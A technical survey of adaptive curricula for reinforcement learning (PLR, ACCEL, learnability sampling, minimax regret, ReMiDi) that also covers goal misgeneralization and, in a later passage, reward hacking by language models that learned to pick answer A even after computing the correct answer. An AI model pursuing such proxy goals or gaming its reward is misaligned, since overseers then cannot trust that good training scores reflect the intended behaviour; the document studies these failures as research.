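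PLR raised the average return on unseen levels across the 16 Procgen games by 28% compared with uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of them. In a set of mazes with locked doors and obstacles, an agent that replayed 6,000 levels did better than one that sampled uniformly from all four billion levels. On the harder mazes, though, PLR found no useful order for the levels during about the first 4,000 updates.

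### Training only on replayed levels

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) changed PLR so that the policy learns only from replayed levels. In this version, Robust PLR, the agent still plays each new random level, but only so that the program can score it.

The reason comes from their analysis of training as a game. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable by at most

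2 × (range of possible returns) × (share of training on random levels).

If half of training uses random levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 1, which excludes no possible result. If no training uses random levels, the agent has a minimax regret policy. As with PAIRED, this guarantee requires accurate regret scores and an equilibrium that training may never reach.

Training on less data also worked better in practice. In the racing game with teacher-drawn tracks, agents trained with Robust PLR beat those trained with the original method on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, after half as many policy updates. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues stress that replay depends entirely on the levels the generator proposes.

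### Two estimates of regret

The original score is not an estimate of regret, so Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two replacements. Both start from the value estimate V. After each step, the agent can compare its old prediction with the reward it received plus its new prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

*Positive value loss*, or PVL, adds up these surprises from each step to the end of the episode, counting later ones less. It replaces negative totals with zero and averages the results over the T steps of the episode:

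PVL = (1/T) · Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k).

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later surprises falls. PVL is high when the episode went better than the agent predicted. It can be a poor estimate of regret because it depends on what the current policy achieves, which may be far from the best possible.

*Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, uses the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, R_max, and averages its distance from the predictions:

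MaxMC = (1/T) · Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

This depends less on the current policy, but R_max is close to the best possible return only if the agent has already played the level well at least once.

### Editing the levels that score well

Random generation rarely produces a good level when there are many parameters to set. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which therefore makes small random changes to levels the agent has just replayed. In a maze, it might add or remove a few walls or move the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program stores the level if its PVL is high enough. Training starts from simple levels such as empty rooms, and the edits accumulate.

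ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. Where this is true, one useful level leads to many more. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time. Robust PLR agents succeeded 25% of the time, and agents trained with the other methods almost never did. On a two-legged walking task, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times as much as Robust PLR. Starting from simple levels mattered more for walking than for mazes.

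For the car, a series of small edits that reduce grip and increase speed could turn a start at 15 m/s on a wet road into one at 20 m/s on snow. A random generator would have to produce that combination in a single draw.

### What the scores select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these methods on JaxNav, a simulated task in which wheeled robots use laser range readings to drive around obstacles to a goal. The methods either did no better than random levels or needed a lot of tuning to beat them. The researchers suspected that the scores used to choose levels were the problem.

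They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They compared each level's scores with its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The first factor is the chance of a successful episode to learn from, and the second is how much room there is to improve. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored highest.

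The levels each method stored over the course of training show the effect. Learnability can't exceed 0.25.

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Chosen for high learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

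By this measure, the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored were hardly better than random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues think the agent's poor value estimates are the cause, since a robot that sees only part of the map can't tell how hard a level is. A small calculation supports this. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, with no discounting (γ = λ = 1), and the agent predicts the same value at every step. The table gives each score, averaged over many episodes, when the agent predicts its success rate correctly and when it predicts 0.8 on every level.

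| Success rate p | Learnability | PVL, correct predictions | MaxMC, correct predictions | PVL, always predicting 0.8 | MaxMC, always predicting 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

PVL equals learnability when the agent's value predictions are correct. If the agent predicts the same value for every level, a level it always solves gets twice the PVL of one it solves half the time, while both get the same MaxMC score.

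### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose an alternative, *Sampling For Learnability* (SFL), which measures success rates directly. In the navigation task, SFL draws 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each. It keeps the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, trains on them for 50 policy updates, then starts again with 5,000 new levels.

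This method uses about 10 million simulated steps to score levels for every 6.6 million it uses for training. The scoring steps take little time because they run in parallel and involve no learning. A run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for Robust PLR. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, the extra steps would take much longer.

To test robustness, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every level. They picked the few per cent on which that agent did worst, ran it on those levels again, and reported the average success rate. The second run matters because the agent may have done badly on some of those levels only by chance.

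A test like this would expose the driving agent that crashes only when grip is below 0.25 and speed is above 17 m/s. With the wider grip range, which starts at 0.1, about 250 of 10,000 solvable levels meet both conditions, so the agent would fail on every level in its worst 2%. The test would still miss failures outside the generator's range and those too rare to appear in 10,000 draws.

With one robot, all the methods did about equally well on average over 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels. In standard mazes, most methods had similar scores on levels designed by people, and SFL again did better on the worst levels. SFL also beat the older methods when there were four robots, and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose tasks have different rules and goals. When the mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed nearly the same.

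Several follow-up experiments suggest that the score is the reason. PLR improved when it used learnability instead of MaxMC. Giving equal weight to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than SFL, but still beat the older methods in single-robot navigation and XLand-Minigrid. Scoring by true regret also worked well in the navigation task when true regret was available and impossible levels were excluded. At least in that task, regret-based methods therefore seem to do poorly because they estimate regret badly.

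SFL applies only when each episode either succeeds or fails and the environment is deterministic. If a level's outcome depended on a coin toss, its learnability would stay at 0.25 even though the agent could learn nothing from it. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats learnability as a workable score for driving, where rewards mostly come from rare events such as reaching the goal or crashing.

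### Levels the agent has never solved

A level that the agent never solves has a learnability of zero, as does a level it always solves. If the car has crashed in every fast start on snow and succeeded in every slow start on a dry road, SFL prioritises neither, even though the agent most needs to practise the fast starts on snow. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection about difficult but feasible settings. Measurement error adds to the problem, because an agent with a true success rate of 2% has an 82% chance of failing ten trials in a row.

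Half of each training batch can stay random, as it does by default in SFL, so that no level drops out completely. In a batch of 256 levels for the car, the random half would include about four with grip below 0.25 and speed above 17 m/s. But Rutherford and colleagues used the half-random mix only in standard mazes, where it worked slightly better than training on selected levels alone. In both navigation settings and in XLand-Minigrid, they trained only on selected levels.

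The program keeps drawing new candidate levels, so a level can enter training as soon as the agent solves it occasionally. A car trained on snow from a starting speed of 15 m/s may begin to survive some starts at 17 m/s, and later some at 20 m/s. This works if difficulty rises gradually and the generator produces the intermediate levels.

It also makes sense to give unsolved levels no priority, because many of them may be impossible. When Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by failure rate without first removing the impossible ones, training went badly. A designer who can calculate which levels are solvable, as with the car's braking distance, can still give priority to solvable levels that the agent hasn't solved.

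### Scores from 2026

In the key-and-door mazes of Mead and colleagues, difficulty does not rise gradually, because moving one wall can suddenly make the key necessary. Their score, *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), looks for episodes that turned out worse than they had promised to. Let E_m be the rewards from the first m steps after some state, plus the agent's discounted prediction of what will follow. Over a stretch of n steps, the estimated regret is

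max(E_0, E_1, …, E_n) − E_n.

MNA averages this over stretches of different lengths and over the whole episode. If the agent picks up the key, predicts success and then wanders away from the door, the level gets a high score. PVL would tend to give the same level a low score, because PVL counts only results better than predicted.

In the key mazes, PLR with MNA did best of the methods that use randomly generated or edited levels. PLR with PVL or MaxMC did extremely poorly, and SFL also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that SFL suffers because learnability uses only the final outcome. But MNA also gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. Without that rule, impossible levels could get high scores when the agent overestimates its chances.

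Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much the policy changes when the agent trains on it. The program makes a trial update on the level, which changes the policy's parameters from θ_old to θ_new, and computes

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α,

where α is the step size. For a small step along the exact gradient, S is approximately the improvement in return on that level. Real updates are noisy, and a squared distance can't be negative, so an update that makes the policy worse can also get a high score. And if the agent fails every time and predicts that it will, there is little for the update to learn from, so S will probably be small.

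PACE agents succeeded in 83% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for both Robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for random levels. The older methods did better on some mazes, such as one version of a 16-room maze where Robust PLR succeeded 97% of the time and PACE 73%. In Craftax, a survival game with a new world in each level, PACE earned an average reward of 31.2. Random levels came second with 27.7, ahead of PLR, Robust PLR and ACCEL. (The paper's summary statistics for Craftax are inconsistent, so these figures are the averages of its results for each level.) Yuan and colleagues chose PACE's settings using the same test levels, which probably inflated its scores.

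| Test | Best score | Scores it beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot navigation and XLand-Minigrid (Rutherford and colleagues) | Learnability | The regret estimates used in PLR |
| Worst levels in standard mazes (Rutherford and colleagues) | Learnability | PVL and MaxMC |
| Standard mazes designed by people (Mead and colleagues) | MNA | PVL and MaxMC |
| Mazes with a key and a locked door (Mead and colleagues) | MNA | Learnability, PVL and MaxMC |
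| Standard mazes designed by people (Yuan and colleagues) | Parameter change | Prediction error and MaxMC |
| Craftax (Yuan and colleagues) | Parameter change | Prediction error and PVL |

Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with learnability or MNA, so it isn't clear which of the three is best in ordinary mazes or in Craftax.

A good score also helps little if the generator never produces the right levels. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model writes new Craftax levels as code. The method picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent mostly fails, and the language model writes another variant. The method then replays levels using PLR's formula with learnability as the score. This raised the average return by 17% over the strongest competing method, and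 agents won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods had never won.

Mitsides and colleagues also found that a low success rate doesn't always mean a level is too hard. Craftax rewards eating and collecting resources, and agents pursued those rewards instead of the level's goal, so a level they were ignoring looked the same as one they couldn't solve. A large bonus for reaching the goal fixed this. The researchers also reserve 20% of every update for the ordinary game, whatever its score. The designer of the driving agent could similarly reserve a share of training for fast starts on snow, even before the car has survived one.

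## How rare starting situations decide which goal is learned

In most of the failures so far, an agent in an unfamiliar situation stood still, fell over or slid off the road. An agent can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere in a new maze, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the upper right corner.

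This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent earns little reward after its environment changes because it capably pursues a different goal from the one its reward describes. The designer's intended goal, here reaching the cheese, is the *true goal*. A goal that leads to much the same behaviour in training, such as reaching the corner, is a *proxy goal*. The reward was correct throughout, since the mouse earned it only for reaching the cheese. Langosco and colleagues think this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad states.

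They also propose a formal test to tell the two failures apart. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule that turns observations into movements. In a small grid, scripted paths that led to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was 7%. The calculation is impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition leaves open how low the reward has to be.

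### Coins at the end of the level

Another of the experiments used CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end and is the only source of reward. After training on 100,000 levels with the coin there, the agent ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. It still picked up the coin more often than it would have by accident if the coin had been invisible.

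This failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more random placement reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

The maze needed more variety than the other game. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, and the mouse kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The two games therefore don't show how many unusual levels are enough in general.

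### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how rare such levels can be. For a given pair of goals, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, for instance, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen constant C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but a maze where walls seal off the cheese is not, because no policy can get any true reward there.

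The car's true goal might be to stay in the lane, and its proxy goal to hold its starting speed. Fast starts on dry roads and slow starts on snow hardly separate the two goals, because the car can get around the bend in its lane at about its starting speed. A fast start on snow is a distinguishing level, because the car has to slow down to stay in the lane.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at some policy within 0.02 of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing on 99% of the levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average is at most 0.01 below the best, so training can stop at this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in every level after deployment, the mouse could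 lose an average of 0.9 per level.

A policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass whenever the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than the tolerance, ε. This is the earlier e/μ(s) calculation applied to a set of levels instead of one state. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Even when α is above ε, a policy can pass while pursuing the wrong goal in some of the distinguishing levels. With 5% distinguishing levels and the same tolerance of 0.02, a mouse that always ignored the cheese away from the corner could lose 0.05 and fail, but one that ignored it in two fifths of those levels would lose at most 0.02 and pass.

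The second theorem concerns minimax regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has regret of at most 0.02 on every level. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0.9 on some levels, which rules it out however rare those levels are. The deployment distribution is a mixture of the same levels, so any policy that meets the 0.02 limit is also within 0.02 of the best average return in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. If the adversary finds only levels close to the worst, the bound loosens in proportion to the adversary's error.

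The same tolerance is much stricter in the second theorem. An agent can neglect rare levels and still come within 0.02 of the best average, but keeping regret to at most 0.02 on every level requires near-perfect play even on the rare ones. The theorem describes what such an agent would do after deployment and gives no method for training one.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see which level it is in. The car that couldn't sense grip had two policies, fast A and cautious B. If we measure regret only against the better of those two, B has the smaller maximum regret, 0.2, which it incurs on dry roads. If the car then drives only on dry roads, B falls 0.2 short of A, which is exactly the shortfall the adjusted guarantee allows, so training for minimax regret does not push B to improve.

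### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three games played on 13-by-13 grids. In each game, they trained agents on a mix of ordinary and distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents only on levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Game | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomisation stopped misgeneralizing |
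| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. An agent trained where keys were scarce tends to collect all ten keys before it finishes opening the three chests.

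Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels they competently pursued the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use. In the corner game, training used 200 million steps in batches of 256 levels, or about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, the mouse still learned to go to the corner, even after training on roughly 15,000 mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

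The regret-based methods were Robust PLR, which replays stored levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. The researchers ran each method once with estimated regret and once with exact regret. They estimated regret as the best return the agent had ever earned on the level minus its latest average return. For exact regret, a program calculated the best possible return. In the corner game, all four combinations learned the true goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

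They worked by choosing distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. As those levels became rarer, most combinations eventually failed too, because a teacher can't replay a level that the generator has never drawn. Only ACCEL with exact regret held up in all three games at every positive share tested. When one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, random generation would have given ACCEL only about 16 such levels in the corner game, but ACCEL could make edited copies of them.

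Training for longer is a simpler remedy, and it helped a little. In the dish game, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% once training went beyond 200 million steps. That fits the first theorem, because longer training should reduce the tolerance. At lower shares, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

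Choosing the levels with the lowest return did not help. In the corner game, typically about 80% of the levels these teachers stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task.

A good average can also hide failures in particular places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse from each setting, keeping the walls and the starting position fixed while moving the cheese through 122 squares. Mice trained with the better methods fetched the cheese from more of the squares, but some still did not fetch it from isolated squares.

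### When the teacher misjudges regret

In the key-and-chest game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation, but it succeeded with exact regret. An agent seldom earns a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so its best past return on such a level tends to be low. This makes the estimated regret low too, even if a good policy could do much better. The problem is smaller on levels with ten chests. ACCEL probably filled its store with edited copies of levels with high estimated regret, so its ability to edit levels became a disadvantage.

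Scores that rely on the agent's value predictions may have a further weakness, because those predictions can depend on a proxy too. Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent on levels where it could walk through the end wall. The agent's predicted value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy and the value predictions depended on different proxies, and neither depended much on the coin.

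Suppose an agent once earned a return of 1 on a level and now predicts 1 throughout it, but misses the coin and earns 0. The MaxMC score measures the gap between the best past return and the predictions, so it is 0 for this level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an estimate that measures the gap between the best past return and the latest one, which is 1 here.

The score that Mead and colleagues proposed in 2026 did better than MaxMC in mazes with a key and a locked door. But those tests measure whether an agent can solve a maze, so they are only indirect evidence about which goal it would pursue when two goals require different actions.

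### When training contains no distinguishing levels

If every training level is non-distinguishing, the reward doesn't favor either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for capable agents in general. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, and training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, then it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

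If the generator produces no distinguishing levels, a teacher can train on them only by creating them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese in one environment, and could move keys and chests but not change their number in another. ACCEL could therefore copy distinguishing levels but not create the first one, so it failed when the generator produced none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that put the cheese in a random place or swapped the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none, under either measure of regret.

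Someone had to make the position of the cheese editable, which amounts to adding levels with the cheese away from the corner to the set that training can draw from. Nobody had to tell the program that the corner was a proxy.

### Which goal an agent prefers

The theorems don't predict which goal an agent will learn when several fit the training levels equally well. The dish game shows that the form of the observations matters. The mouse saw the maze as a stack of grids. One grid marked the cheese, and six identical grids marked the dish because the researchers wanted to make it more prominent. With a single grid for each, every method was fairly robust, even at low shares of distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish grid made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold in the table therefore depends on how many grids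 marked the dish.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these preferences directly by training 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze. Some agents were trained in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. Each agent was then offered pairs of objects that it had not had to choose between in training. The choices were mostly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one case, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks, so a designer can't assume that the same kind of feature will always matter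 more.

Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young did not mix rare levels into training, but their result suggests that levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy might help less late in training, once the agent has settled on the proxy.

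An experiment with language models gives some support to this. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward on every question. In tests where the correct answer could be in any position, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and was 31% accurate, compared with 82% accuracy after training on shuffled answers. Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems, so the same ambiguous training does not mislead every model.

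Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers shuffled. Some recovered almost fully, but others kept choosing A too often. Two of the three runs of one small model still chose it about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. The researchers compared only fully biased with fully shuffled training, so the results don't show whether including a few shuffled questions from the start would have prevented the problem.

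The agent's initial tendencies can also decide which goal it learns. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified agent that chooses among several fixed policies. If two of them earn the same top reward in training, the one that starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other. They also built a language model to contain two such policies. Training it on questions with one label raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but cut its accuracy on the same questions with another label from 40% to zero. This shows that training can favour a policy that succeeds on the training questions but fails elsewhere, though the model was built in a way that made this failure easy to produce.

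### Whether the right levels and rewards exist

The case for minimax regret assumes that an agent can train on distinguishing levels once a teacher has found them. This assumption is reasonable in the coin and cheese examples. A designer who suspects a particular proxy can often deal with it without an adversary, by moving the cheese in a large share of the levels. Regret-based methods are more useful when the simulator can already produce a distinguishing level but nobody has realised that it matters, such as a fast start on snow in a simulator that varies grip and speed separately. For simulators that lack the relevant feature, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert what to do when it notices an unfamiliar situation.

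The argument also assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels, which is harder to defend. Those levels are unusual by definition, so a designer is least likely to have checked the reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in such cases. For example, a designer who has only seen cheese in the corner might reward the mouse for reaching the corner. Under that reward, the mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has no regret in any maze, so a regret-based teacher gives no priority to the mazes that would reveal the mistake.

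## Where adaptive distributions leave regions untrained

A teacher that picks levels with high regret ought to fill the gaps it leaves in training. If the car crashes on a level that it could have driven safely, its regret there is high, so the teacher picks that level, the car trains on it, and the crashes stop. Mead and colleagues restate the formal counterpart, the minimax regret guarantee that the agent can solve every solvable level under certain conditions.

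The informal argument makes five assumptions:

1. The teacher can propose every starting state that matters.
2. Levels on which the agent fails get high scores.
3. Training on those levels makes the agent better at them.
4. The agent keeps a skill after the teacher drops the levels that taught it.
5. Behaviour that is right at the teacher's frequencies is also right at the frequencies in deployment.

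The first two are already doubtful, because no teacher can propose a level that its generator and edits never produce, such as a maze with the cheese outside the corner, and the usual scores can rank a level the agent has mastered above one it keeps failing. The other three can fail even when the teacher can reach every level and scores them all correctly.

### High regret with nothing left to learn

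In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe a failure they call *regret stagnation*. Their main example uses two T-shaped mazes that the agent can't tell apart, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. If it turns left with probability q, its average return when the goal is on the left is 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret there is 2(1 − q). When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The maximum of the two regrets is lowest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1, and further training can't reduce it.

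The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which the agent can distinguish from the T-mazes and could learn to solve. Reaching the goal in one of these earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is never above 0.9. Once the agent has learned to toss a coin at the junction, the T-mazes have the highest regret of all the levels, and they keep it. A teacher that maximises regret exactly will then draw each T-maze half the time and never draw an ordinary maze. An agent that fails in every ordinary maze still has a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can do better. (The guarantee about solving every solvable level does not apply here, since no single policy can reliably solve both T-mazes.)

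Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an identity that helps to explain this. An agent's average regret over a mixture of levels equals its shortfall from the best single policy for that mixture plus the *irreducible regret* that even this policy would have. For the coin-tossing agent in the T-mazes, the shortfall is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1. For an agent that fails in every ordinary maze, the shortfall is up to 0.9 and the irreducible regret is 0. Training can remove only the shortfall, but the teacher ranks levels by total regret.

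Beukman and colleagues tested this with Robust PLR, giving it exact regret to rule out scoring errors as the cause. It trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another test, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64, with a reward of 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The teacher could hide the answer, which also made the rewards ten times as large. With the answer hidden, random guessing gives an average reward of about −9.7, so regret is about 19.7. With the answer visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely with the answer hidden. Its agent learned to guess correctly about one time in 64 in that case, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

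Stagnation doesn't always do this much damage. When the teacher could blindfold the agent, it was blindfolded in nearly all the replayed levels, but the agent still solved many ordinary mazes.

### Removing the levels that block the rest

The repair that Beukman and colleagues propose is called *ReMiDi*, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. It works in rounds:

1. The agent and the teacher train as usual until they reach an equilibrium.
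2. The program bars the teacher from the levels it was using.
3. Training resumes on the remaining levels. The agent must keep its behaviour in any situation that could have come up on the barred levels, but can change what it does everywhere else.
4. The program repeats this until the teacher has used every level.

If every round reaches an equilibrium, the largest regret over all levels stays at its minimum. The largest regret on the levels not yet used stays the same or falls with each round.

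In the maze experiment, ReMiDi began with the T-mazes, then moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of them than Robust PLR. In the lever game, it matched Robust PLR when the answer was hidden and was always right when the answer was visible. The researchers also trained simulated robots to walk, but the teacher could instead set a task that required a particular action the robot had no way of knowing. Robust PLR spent most of its training on these guessing games. On ordinary walking, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with Robust PLR, and a two-legged robot scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with Robust PLR.

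The main drawback is that the program must determine whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their environments, but in larger ones the program might have to learn a model to estimate it. In theory, ReMiDi can need as many rounds as there are levels, though in practice the researchers ran only a few. Fixing the agent's early behaviour can also hurt its later performance. If a barred level and a remaining one begin with the same observations, the agent can't change how it acts during that opening, even if another choice would suit the remaining level better.

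Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level. Another is that existing methods estimate regret badly, which presumably spreads training over more levels by accident. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation worse.

Regret on a level can also stay high because the agent's network has lost the ability to reduce it, even though the agent could reduce it in principle. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents for two billion steps on Kinetix, a large family of randomly generated physics tasks. In the most complex version, PLR kept prioritizing levels with low learnability. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, its value predictions became less accurate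 at ranking good outcomes above bad ones, and its internal representations became less varied.

The researchers then changed only the learner, capping the size of its weights and having it predict values as probabilities over a set of ranges instead of as single numbers. These changes improved results across PLR, ACCEL and SFL with the same number of training steps, so at least some of the stalled progress came from the learner and not from the choice of levels. The improvement does not prove that growing weights were the cause. PLR also earned higher returns than domain randomisation even while its network showed these warning signs.

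### Skills that fade when practice stops

A teacher moves on when a level no longer scores well, but a neural network can lose a skill while it trains on something else, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (2025), an agent worked through progressively harder visual tasks until its reward suddenly dropped to zero, and the researchers stopped training after 18 million episodes. One version of the open-source Go program KataGo trained only on 9-by-9 boards for the last few months of its training, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns users that it "will have forgotten" how to judge other sizes. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) argues that language models can also forget earlier material during training on mathematics.

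Changing the order of the levels doesn't always help. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the final task requires two decisions, and each of two training tasks teaches only one. Practising either task overwrites what the agent learned from the other, so the agent never has both skills at once, however often the designer alternates between the tasks.

The usual remedy is to keep returning to old levels. PLR's staleness term does this, and Florensa and colleagues add 100 old starts to each round. *CTSAC* (2025), a method for robot exploration, keeps every earlier environment in the pool when it adds a harder one. These measures work only if the old levels come up often enough, and each level's share of training shrinks as the pool grows.

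Some scores can also miss a forgotten skill. Suppose the car succeeds every time from a fast start on snow, the teacher moves on to wet bends, and at the next check the car fails every time on snow. The learnability of the snow start is 0 at both checks, so this score would not lead the teacher back to it. A score that compares the latest return with the best past return on the same level would detect the loss, but only if the program still has the level stored and tries it again.

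### Ice that the driver cannot see

Suppose that some bends have ice on them that the driver can't see, and it has to choose a speed before it can find out. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry road and −5 on ice. Driving slowly always earns 0.3. If a share p of bends are icy, driving fast earns an average of

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−5) = 1 − 6p.

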